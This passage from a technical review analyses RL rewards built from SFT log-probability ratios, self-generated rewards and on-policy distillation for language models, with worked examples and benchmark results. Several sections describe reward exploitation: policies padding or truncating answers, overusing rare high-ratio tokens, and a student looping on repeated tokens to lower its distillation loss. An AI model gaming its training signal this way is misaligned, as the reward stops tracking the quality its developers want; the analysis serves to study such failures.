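The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so if the SFT log-probability alone is the reward, every extra token lowers the total. At an average token probability of 0.8, a 20-token answer totals about −4.5 and a 200-token answer about −45. The policy can also gain by stopping mid-answer. Where the SFT model gives the end-of-response token a probability of only 0.01, stopping adds −4.6 to the total, which is still better than finishing the solution properly if that would add −10. Li and colleagues prove the simplest case, that continuing always gives a lower total than stopping when the end token is already the most likely next token.

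A baseline corrects this because it also gives every token a negative log-probability, and the two roughly cancel. But the cancellation is not exact. In any state, the average reward of a token sampled from the SFT model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\right] = \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,\|\,\pi_b\big] \ge 0.$$

The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, so at first each additional token raises the total reward on average. The baseline thus turns a length penalty into a length bonus, which grows with the distance between the two models in the ratio.

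Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran into this bonus in *Self-Rewarding PPO*. Their baseline was the pretrained model, which is further from the SFT model than a halfway checkpoint is. When they gave the reward token by token, the answers kept getting longer and their quality fell. Almost every token had a non-negative reward, and the end token's reward did not distinguish it from the others. Response length is therefore the first thing to watch in such a run. A steady fall suggests that the baseline is missing or weak, and a steady rise suggests that it is too far from the SFT model.

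### Extrapolating the fine-tuning change

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution for any reward. If the SFT model is the reference for the penalty and the log-ratio is the reward, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_b(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms makes the meaning plainer:

$$\log\pi^* = \log\pi_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log\pi_{\text{SFT}} - \log\pi_b\big) + \text{constant}.$$

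Fine-tuning moved the log-probabilities from the baseline's values to the SFT model's. RL with this reward extrapolates that change, moving the log-probabilities a further $1/\beta$ times as far in the same direction.

Suppose the SFT model gives two tokens, A and B, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the baseline gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The ratios of SFT to baseline probability are 1.5 and 0.67, so at $\beta = 1$ the unnormalised weights are 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 and 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.27. Dividing by their sum gives A a probability of 0.77.

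| $\beta$ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 4.56 | 0.053 | 0.989 |
| 0.1 | 34.6 | 0.0069 | 0.9998 |

The SFT model had only a mild preference for A, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy picks A almost every time. This helps if A is the correct overtime rate and fine-tuning had not gone far enough. But the formula would amplify the preference by the same factor if A were just the expert's habit of writing "Total earnings".

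The reward depends on the ratio and not on how likely the token was, so the policy may learn to overuse rare tokens. Suppose there is also a token C, which fine-tuning raised from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a ratio of 100, and the probabilities of A and B are almost the same as before. The optimal policy writes C less than 1 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$, about 40 per cent at 0.5, and practically always at 0.2, though the SFT model hardly ever would. A policy that drifts into odd text while its reward rises may have found such a token.

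In practice, the KL penalty is only one of the limits on how far the policy extrapolates. Dense-Path REINFORCE uses a KL weight of 0.00001, which would make the exponent 100,000. The optimal policy would then put almost all its probability on one response per prompt, the one with the highest ratio. Training evidently stops far short of that, so the step size and the number of updates determine how far the policy extrapolates. Zhang and colleagues use weights of 0.2 or 0.5, which give exponents of 5 or 2.

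### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 prompt–response pairs from Open-Orca, an open dataset in which language models wrote many of the answers. The RL stage reused the same prompts, so new prompts cannot explain any gain. All four models used the same hyperparameters, with one rollout per prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per response. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of its SFT model on instructions from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA. A tie counted as half a win.

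The trained models won between 55.2 and 66.8 per cent of these comparisons. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores conversations from 1 to 10, they scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than SFT. For every model and all three sets of instructions, their win rates were also higher than those of SPIN, which trains a model to prefer the demonstrations to its own answers.

The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, are more informative. These are the win rates against SFT on AlpacaEval:

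| Base model | Full method | Same reward, paid at the end | Value term kept | No baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 | 46.6 | 53.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 65.6 | 63.5 | 50.6 |

Removing the baseline hurt performance the most, lowering scores by 10 to 20 points across the three sets of instructions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the trained model was worse than the SFT model it started from. This is consistent with the bias towards short answers.

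The "value term" comes from the proof that equates SFT with inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward is $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$ and $V$ is the soft value read from the logits. The two $V$ terms are potential-based shaping and only add $V(s_t)$ to each return, so in theory they leave the expected gradient unchanged. Keeping them still lowered scores by 1.8 to 8.9 points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in $V$, which is plausible because SFT leaves the level of the logits arbitrary. Their formula for this variant contains no baseline model, yet the variant beat the no-baseline version by at least 7.9 points everywhere. The two should share the same length bias, so Li and colleagues probably kept the baseline in that run.

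They also tried discount factors from 0.93 to 1, and every model did best at 1. At 0.95, a reward 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6 per cent of its value, so a token gets little credit or blame for its later effects. The last ablation took the baseline from different points in the fine-tuning run, and a checkpoint near the middle worked best. An early checkpoint gives large, noisy rewards, while a late one is so close to the SFT model that little signal remains. In the extrapolation formula, RL exaggerates the changes that fine-tuning made after the baseline checkpoint. With an early baseline, these include the model's initial learning of how to format an answer, most of which a halfway baseline leaves out.

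The evidence for credit assignment is one worked example, the pay problem with its planted error. Li and colleagues write the wrong overtime rate as 2.2 × 10. The "2" before the decimal point received a low reward, and the wrong total at the end scored lower than the right one, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed. A dense reward should behave this way, but Li and colleagues do not report how often the reward finds errors that models make by themselves.

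### Self-Rewarding PPO

Zhang and colleagues sum the log-ratios over the response and give the total as a reward at the last token. They train using PPO with a critic, and their RL prompts mostly come from a different dataset than their demonstrations. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on TULU-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 instruction examples, and then ran PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback.

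| Benchmark | SFT | Self-Rewarding PPO |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions), loose / strict | 42.45 / 40.53 | 47.60 / 41.37 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 46.47 | 46.93 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), with / without written reasoning | 23.88 / 26.34 | 24.33 / 26.56 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled / plain win rate | 8.95 / 4.60 | 12.47 / 13.23 |
| Average of the four | 29.96 | 32.43 |

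More SFT did not produce the same gain. Training for six epochs instead of two lowered the average to 24.22, mostly because maths accuracy fell to 29.04. On LLaMA3-8B, the loose IFEval score rose from 28.42 to 41.49, while PPO with a public reward model trained on human preferences reached 31.06.

About 60 per cent of Mistral's average gain comes from AlpacaEval, where the plain win rate nearly tripled but the length-controlled rate rose by 3.5 points. The length-controlled rate tries to correct for a language-model judge's tendency to favour longer answers. In another set-up, Zhang and colleagues added 9,000 UltraFeedback prompts with answers by GPT-4 to the SFT data. RL then raised the plain win rate from 16.21 to 21.18 on Mistral-7B and from 14.29 to 23.48 on LLaMA3-8B, but the length-controlled rate fell slightly, from 22.63 to 21.73 and from 19.72 to 19.20. So the apparent gain in conversation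 was mostly due to longer answers. Li and colleagues report only plain win rates, and their reward also includes a small bonus for length, so some of their gain may have the same cause.

Length cannot so easily explain the maths results in that set-up, because GSM8K checks the final answer. Accuracy rose from 35.18 to 41.39 on Mistral-7B and from 47.31 to 53.22 on LLaMA3-8B. This is a real benefit, but it is slightly puzzling because both SFT models were worse at maths than their pretrained models. A simple reading of the extrapolation formula would therefore predict a further decline. Perhaps fine-tuning had taught the models something useful about maths that other changes masked, or perhaps training on the model's own samples helps for reasons the formula does not capture.

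Zhang and colleagues also say that the reward is likely to transfer poorly to new prompts if the pretrained model is small and generalises badly, if the demonstrations are of low quality, or if SFT has overfitted to them. Overlap between the SFT prompts and the RL prompts made the reward more robust.

### Token by token, or all at the end?

The two studies seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues had to abandon per-token rewards because answers grew without limit, and found that a single reward at the end of the answer worked. Li and colleagues found per-token rewards better throughout, and on Mistral-7B a single reward at the end left the model worse than SFT. Both studies included Mistral-7B among their base models, but Zhang and colleagues do not say which model they used for the per-token run.

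Without discounting, giving the reward at the end of a response instead of at each token does not change the objective. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a padded response gets the same total reward either way. Zhang and colleagues write that giving the reward at the end removed the incentive for excessive length, but because the objective is the same, the difference must come from how the algorithm estimates each token's advantage.

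PPO usually estimates a token's advantage by adding up the critic's prediction errors from that token onwards, with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step. Zhang and colleagues use a factor of 0.95. Suppose the critic has learned nothing yet and predicts zero everywhere, and a response of 100 tokens receives a reward of 0.1 per token. If the reward is given token by token, a token far from the end gets an advantage of about 2 and the end token gets 0.1, so continuing looks much better than stopping. If the total of 10 is given at the end instead, the end token gets 10, a token 20 places earlier gets 3.6, and the first token gets 0.06, so stopping looks very good. An accurate critic would remove this difference, but critics for language models are seldom accurate. The difference would explain the runaway length, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

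The failure in the other study needs a different explanation. With REINFORCE, giving the whole reward at the end credits every token with the full total, including the rewards that came before it. Those earlier rewards leave the expected gradient unchanged but add noise. If token rewards varied independently, including them would double the variance of an average token's return. That seems enough to explain the small gaps on the other three models, between 0.6 and 5.8 points over the three sets of instructions, but perhaps not the 14.4 points on Mistral-7B. A single unstable run could produce a gap that large, and the published win rates have no error ranges. Giving the whole reward at the end failed only on Mistral-7B, since it still beat SFT on the other three models in every comparison.

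A critic reduces noise, but that probably doesn't explain why giving the reward at the end worked for Zhang and colleagues, since Li and colleagues also tried PPO with the reward at the end and saw no significant difference from REINFORCE. The studies differ more in other settings. Zhang and colleagues' KL weight is at least 20,000 times larger and their learning rate about ten times smaller, so their policy stays much closer to the SFT model, where a noisy gradient can do less harm. Neither study varies these settings while holding the rest fixed. A developer who wants to use the reward would do best to try both forms on several random seeds and compare them at equal response length.

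### A reward from one model alone

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go without a baseline. They read the logits as soft values, by the same equivalence between SFT and inverse reinforcement learning, and recover a reward that they call endogenous. Its total for a response is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \log\hat\pi(y\mid x) + V(x),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model and $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. (They include a temperature, which is set to 1 here.) The prompt term cancels when comparing two answers to one prompt, so this reward ranks answers by their probability. If the same model is also the reference for the KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to $\hat\pi^{\,1+1/\beta}$. That sharpens the model's existing preferences. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at $\beta = 1$, and at the value of 0.01 used in the experiment the likelier answer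 wins outright.

Li, Xu and colleagues claim to prove that this step improves the model. Their upper bound on the shortfall from the expert grows with the square of the response length for the original model, but only linearly after RL. However, a tighter upper bound does not show that a policy is better, and both bounds depend on the largest log-probability error over all tokens and states, which can be enormous. The more basic problem is that the theorem assumes the expert is optimal for the true reward plus an entropy bonus. This makes the true reward of a response equal to its log-probability under the expert, plus a constant. A policy that always gives the expert's most probable answer then scores higher than the expert, so sharpening counts as an improvement almost by definition.

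The reward did rank answers fairly well. The test was RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model, the endogenous reward averaged 70.2 per cent. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1, and a method that asks the same Qwen model whether an answer is correct scored 64.6. The average hides a wide spread, though:

| RM-Bench category | Endogenous reward |
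|---|---|
| Safety | 91.2 |
| Chat | 84.7 |
| Maths | 56.7 |
| Code | 53.2 |
| Pairs labelled "hard" | 49.4 |

Guessing would score 50, so the reward was good at picking acceptable conversation, weak at picking correct code, and no better than chance on the hard pairs, where asking the model directly scored 57.8. Qwen's developers had trained this model with reinforcement learning after SFT, so its rankings do not show what next-token prediction alone would produce.

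The reward also depends heavily on the instructions that precede the question. On a dataset of preferences from four fields, a prompt written for academic users gave the preferred academic answer the higher reward 76.9 per cent of the time. With the prompt for entertainment, accuracy on the same pairs fell to 30.4 per cent. Li, Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a developer can change the standard of judgement without retraining. But a badly chosen prompt can also reverse the reward.

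For the RL test they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths, with a frozen copy of itself as the reward. Its average over five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest on AIME 2024, from 19.0 to 20.4. In the one response they print from before training, the model fails the problem, rambles and starts writing Python code. After training, its answer is short and clear. A bias towards short, probable answers helps a model that rambles. Sampling the original model at a lower temperature also favours its more probable tokens and needs no training, but the paper tests both models at a temperature of 0.6 and does not include that comparison.

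Li, Xu and colleagues say that a second round would bring no further improvement, because the new policy is already optimal for its own reward. They also warn that a model trained on rewards from its own probabilities will reinforce its own errors and biases, and they suggest adding occasional corrections from people or rules.

### Sensitivity to wording

All these rewards are computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, but the same idea can be expressed in different tokens. Razin, Lin and colleagues (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025) studied the consequences by comparing two reward models trained on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The implicit model scores a response by the log-ratio of its own probability for the response to a reference model's. The explicit model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the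 whole response.

In a controlled test, explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, with four wordings of each. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still scored 100 per cent, but the implicit models scored about 2 per cent because they preferred disagreement nearly every time.

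The probabilities of all next tokens must sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers those of its competitors, the strongest of which is often a synonym. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer likewise raises the probability of other wordings of the same wrong answer. An explicit reward model avoids this because its internal representations of sentences with similar meanings are similar.

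Results on ordinary data were less extreme. With models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy was as follows:

| Training data and test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, same kind of data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback, moved to maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH, same kind of data | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH, maths answers in other wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
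| RewardMATH, moved to chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed, but as well or better when the subject changed. Razin and colleagues also ruled out a popular explanation, that implicit models rank answers badly because ranking them well would require being able to write good ones. They trained an implicit model to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. It was right 99.3 per cent of the time but could not produce a single correct route. Removing the reference model did not close the gap between implicit and explicit models either, so the endogenous reward does not avoid the problem by doing without one.

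How far does this carry over to ratios that come from SFT? The competition between tokens certainly does. Razin and colleagues derive how one training step changes the log-probabilities when the internal representations stay fixed. If we keep only the part for the preferred response, their formula describes a step of SFT. In a single context, a step on the demonstrated token $y$ changes the log-probability of token $v$ in proportion to

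$$\mathbb{1}[v=y] - \pi(v) - \pi(y) + \sum_u \pi(u)^2,$$

where the first term is 1 if $v$ is the demonstrated token and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after "5 ×" the model gives "12" a probability of 0.5, an opening bracket 0.3 and "22" 0.2. The bracket begins the harmless alternative "(1.2 × 10)". The sum of squares is 0.38. After a step on "12", the three log-probabilities change in the proportions +0.38, −0.42 and −0.32. The harmless alternative falls further than the mistake, because it was more probable to begin with. A log-ratio between the model after this step and the model before it would reward "22" above the bracket.

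Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and other demonstrations that use the bracket would raise its probability again. There are also reasons to expect a milder problem than in the controlled test. SFT has no rejected answers to make less likely, which was one of the two effects that reversed the rankings. The policy also starts with the SFT model's wording, where the ratio is most reliable, and drifts away only as training proceeds. The better results on new subjects may help explain why Zhang and colleagues' reward worked on new prompts.

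None of the studies of SFT-derived ratios measured this directly. One could test it with little compute and no training by having another model reword correct and faulty solutions without changing the mathematics, then checking whether the ratio still ranks them the same way.

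## A teacher's token probabilities as a dense reward

The ratio rewards in the previous section compare two frozen models, so a token that fine-tuning made more likely earns the same positive reward however often the policy writes it. On-policy distillation puts the policy itself in the place of the baseline. The policy, which this literature calls the student, writes a response, and another model, the teacher, scores each token by

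$$r_t = \log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Suppose that after "5 ×" in the pay problem the student gives "12" a probability of 0.7 and "22" a probability of 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.01. The reward for writing "12" is log(0.95/0.7) = +0.31, and the reward for writing "22" is log(0.01/0.2) = −3.00. The reward for "12" shrinks to zero as the student's probability approaches 0.95.

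The procedure in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a report of October 2025, stays close to ordinary RL:

1. Sample responses from the student and record its log-probability for each token.
2. Run the teacher over the same responses to get its log-probabilities.
3. Subtract the student's from the teacher's and use the difference as the token's advantage.
4. Update the student with a policy gradient and go back to step 1.

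The teacher scores each response in one forward pass and generates no text itself. The scores do not depend on a final answer, so training can use unfinished responses.

### The best student is a copy of the teacher

The token scores of a response add up to $\log\pi_T(y\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Averaged over the student's own responses, the total is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T\big].$$

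This is the reverse KL divergence with its sign changed, so the total is highest when the student copies the teacher exactly, errors included.

Maximising this total exactly means crediting each token with its own score and the scores of all later tokens. Most implementations use only the token's own score, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. *GR-OPD* (2026) splits the exact gradient into two parts. The first reduces disagreement with the teacher in the states the student already reaches, and the second changes which states it reaches. Using only a token's own score drops the second part.

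Including later scores in a token's reward doesn't change the optimum if the student can match the teacher everywhere, but a small student often can't. Suppose the teacher opens the pay problem with the overtime rate half the time and with an equation half the time, and the student would lose 2 points in later scores if it tried the equation. If each token is rewarded only with its own score, the student learns to choose each opening half the time. If later scores are included, the best probabilities are proportional to 0.5 and $0.5\,e^{-2}$, so the student chooses the overtime rate 88 per cent of the time.

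The soft equations for inverse reinforcement learning suggest why a discount factor of zero can work here, even though Li and colleagues found that 1 worked best with their frozen ratio. If the teacher is soft-optimal for some reward, its log-probability for a token equals $Q - V$, which already includes the value of what follows.

Rewarding each token with only its own score also makes updates less noisy. With $T$ tokens, this adds $T$ score terms to one gradient estimate, while the full method, which also credits each token with later scores, can add about $T^2$. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive worst-case variance bounds that grow as $T^4$ for the full method and $T^2$ for own scores. The real gap may be much smaller, but in their toy experiment, putting more weight on later scores made the gradient noisier and training less stable.

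The evidence from language models is mixed. Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit from discount factors above zero. In *β-OPSD* (2026), including later scores raised accuracy on three mathematics competitions: from 49.44 to 50.56 per cent on AIME 2024, from 32.78 to 38.33 on AIME 2025, and from 13.06 to 16.67 on HMMT 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, so repeated runs would help to determine whether including later scores improves accuracy.

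### What the Thinking Machines study measured

The main experiment began with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. SFT on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger model raised its score on AIME 2024 to 60 per cent. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts and four responses to each.

| Way from 60 to 70 per cent | Student compute (FLOPs) | Teacher compute (FLOPs) |
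|---|---|---|
| More SFT, up to 2 million prompts | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Thinking Machines Lab estimates that on-policy distillation uses 9 times less compute than SFT if the SFT answers already exist, and about 30 times less if the teacher has to write them first. The SFT row of its table is extrapolated from smaller runs. The table also counts the compute of a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the teacher actually used was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better, so the estimate is conservative on that point. The lab also cites results from the Qwen team, in which RL reached 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours and on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800.

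In a second, more direct comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in under 10 steps, and the researchers estimate that it needed 50 to 100 times less compute in total than RL. That figure covers only copying the skill, not the RL training that produced the teacher.

They also show one scored response, to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treats the question as plain arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to tokens that begin the misleading phrases and almost none to the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from what came before. In the pay problem, the same pattern would give "22" a heavy penalty and the addition that produces 510 almost none.

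### Aiming past the teacher

A student that can only copy its teacher is of limited use when the teacher is the best model available. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract the log-probability under a reference model, which turns the objective into KL-penalised RL with $\beta = 1$. They then multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\lambda\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

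The optimal policy satisfies

$$\log\pi^* = \log\pi_T + (\lambda-1)\big(\log\pi_T-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \text{constant}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the reference cancels and the target is the teacher's distribution. Above 1, the target is farther from the reference than the teacher is, by the same extrapolation as with an SFT ratio. If the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.4, with token B taking the rest, the target for A is 0.65 at $\lambda = 1.25$. Self-Rewarding PPO extrapolates much further, with the equivalent of $\lambda = 3$ or 6.

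Yang and colleagues made their first teachers by applying RL to Qwen3-4B, separately for maths and code, and distilled each back into the original model. In the second setting, the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model. These are the average scores:

| Setting | Student before | Teacher | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, maths | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Same size, code | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
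| Larger teacher, maths | 15.4 | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |

Another 100 steps of RL raised the maths teacher's score only to 46.9, so a lack of training does not explain why the student overtook it. At $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and scores fell, perhaps because the student overused tokens with accidentally high ratios.

Answers also grew longer as $\lambda$ increased. Yang and colleagues suspect a length bias in the reward, but RL had also made the teachers more verbose than the original model, and extrapolation would exaggerate that difference. With a larger teacher, the best reference was the teacher's own version from before RL, because the ratio then isolates what RL changed, but few developers have access to that version.

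The formula for the optimum applies to whole responses, whereas Yang and colleagues credit each token only with its own score. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that when the target combines several models by multiplying their probabilities, the best probability for a token also depends on every possible continuation. Training each token only on its own score therefore has a somewhat different target policy whenever $\lambda \neq 1$.

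### When the demonstration supplies the teacher

A developer with demonstrations but no stronger model can get a teacher from the model itself. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, put the demonstration $c$ into the model's prompt and ask for a response of its own. This prompted copy serves as the teacher, while the student sees only the question. The reward for a token becomes

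$$r_t = \log\pi(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the demonstration contains "5 × 12 = 60", the prompted copy should assign "22" a much lower probability than the student does. It should still assign a reasonable probability to "(1.2 × 10)", which is another way to write the rate, whereas SFT on this demonstration would push that probability down. The method depends on in-context learning, a model's ability to use examples in its prompt without further training.

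Shenfeld and colleagues interpret this as inverse reinforcement learning, assuming that the prompted model approximates the best policy close to the current one. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right call 42 per cent of the time alone and 100 per cent of the time with the demonstration. The 100 per cent figure is weak support for the assumption because the demonstration answers the same question. The prompted model also stayed closer to the original than an SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26, which is more informative.

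One experiment taught a model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The model got 89 per cent of test questions fully right after self-distillation, compared with 80 per cent after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98 per cent for self-distillation and 80 per cent for SFT.

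Another test used medical questions whose demonstrations contained answers but no reasoning. SFT lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and shortened its responses by 29 per cent. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent, and the responses kept most of their length.

On science questions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 7 points higher than with SFT and the 7-billion model 4 points higher, but the 3-billion model scored lower. Training took about 2.5 times the compute of SFT and four times as long. The method also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length.

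The derivation uses reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues used forward KL on the student's text because it worked best. Their training is therefore no longer equivalent to maximising the reward above. Training on the student's own text still helped, since it did better than two ways of learning from text the same teacher had written.

### Feedback in the prompt

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to tasks that have a verifier but no demonstrations. After a failed attempt, the teacher's prompt contains error messages, a successful attempt by the same model if there is one, or both. The teacher then rescores the failed attempt.

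Qwen3-8B trained with this method scored 48.8 per cent on competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2 per cent when trained with an improved version of GRPO. In a second test, on science and tool use, the only feedback was whether an answer was correct, so the teacher received only the model's own successful attempts. The method averaged 70.2 per cent over two models and five tasks, and GRPO averaged 66.6. Most of that difference comes from chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where the scores were 80.0 and 56.7. GRPO scored higher in three of the ten comparisons.

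In their ablation, scoring the 100 most likely tokens at each position worked better than scoring only one. Averaging the scores into a single advantage for the whole response worked worst but still beat GRPO, so the feedback helped even without finer-grained credit. Assigning credit more finely improved the results further.

The teacher shares the student's parameters, so the two may drift together. With an unrestrained teacher, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8 per cent with a frozen teacher and 49.3 per cent with a slowly updated one. Model size also mattered. Self-distillation did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and on Qwen3-0.6B, combining the two methods' advantage estimates worked better than self-distillation alone.

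The versions differ in what a developer must have:

| Version | Access to models | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teacher | Its log-probabilities for text the student wrote | Same tokenizer as the student |
| Scaled reward | The same, plus a reference model | A cautious choice of $\lambda$ |
| Self-distillation from demonstrations | The student's own weights | A demonstration for each prompt and good in-context learning |
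| Self-distillation from feedback | The student's own weights | A verifier or error messages, and good in-context learning |

*Pass the Baton* (2026) lists variants for teachers from other model families and for teachers that return only text.

### Unfamiliar text and unsuitable teachers

When training uses the student's text, the teacher has to score passages it would rarely write. If the student mistakenly writes "5 × 22 =", a good teacher gives "110" a high probability because it is the correct product, but may also give some probability to "wait, that's wrong". *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes this split between continuing a mistake and correcting it, and calls the problem prefix failure.

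*O²PD* (2026) measured this on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The teacher solved 85.8 per cent of the problems alone, and the student solved 73.8 per cent. When the teacher had to continue from the student's partial solutions, its accuracy fell, and longer partial solutions lowered it further. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline along incorrect solutions, so it trains on the whole response when the student succeeds but only on the opening when the student fails.

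*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained the student only on problems it currently got wrong. The student's divergence from the teacher fell during training, but so did its accuracy on new problems. This combination is the clearest sign that training is going wrong, and a developer who watches only the training loss will miss it.

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But the student may lower it by repeating itself. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop of repeated tokens to which the teacher also assigns high probability, so the tokens receive no penalty. Suppose entering a loop loses 3 points and the next 1,000 tokens lose none, while 1,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning lose 0.01 each. The loop then loses 3 points and the reasoning loses 10. A perfect copy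 of the teacher would lose nothing, but an imperfect student can improve its total by looping.

Some failures come from mismatched tokenization. Fu and colleagues used a teacher built from the same model as the student, yet the two sometimes split the marker that opens a passage of reasoning into different tokens. The student was then penalized for correct text. Ignoring such tokens raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 36.4 to 40.7. Their main proposal, which compares the two models over the teacher's most likely tokens instead of the one the student wrote, reached 41.7 without that fix, so the simple fix alone achieved most of the gain.

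A more capable teacher is not always more useful for training. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher tested failed with a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Training outcomes could be predicted from how well each teacher's scores separated the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A developer could measure this separation on a few hundred responses before training.

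### The student learns from a teacher that has seen the answer

In self-distillation, the teacher reads information that the student never sees, and the student can learn to write as if it had seen it. Some of the student models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed these phrases. Such leaks don't necessarily become more frequent during training. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), their frequency on TauBench, a test for tool-using agents, did not rise.

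A teacher with the solution in its prompt also gives a low probability to phrases like "wait" or "let me check", because it has little need for them. This lowers the student's reward for writing them, even though the student may need them. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and warns of confident wrong answers.

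Hübotter and colleagues count shorter responses as an advantage, and they often are. In their example, a chemistry question with four numerical options, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, reasoned in circles and chose the wrong answer. The self-distilled model used 764 tokens and chose the right one. But in the passage they print from its response, it wrote that such values typically lie between 2 and 3, then picked the only option in that range. This could be sound chemical judgement or a confident guess. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, argues that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, which makes a full worked answer risky to show.

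### Fewer different answers

The student may also produce a narrower range of answers. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied the divergence and the source of the training text separately. Reverse KL lowered the student's entropy and forward KL raised it. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, an effect two to three times smaller than that of the divergence, so the usual loss of variety comes mainly from reverse KL.

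A formula in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) helps to explain this. For a given state, reverse KL pushes the logit of token $v$ by

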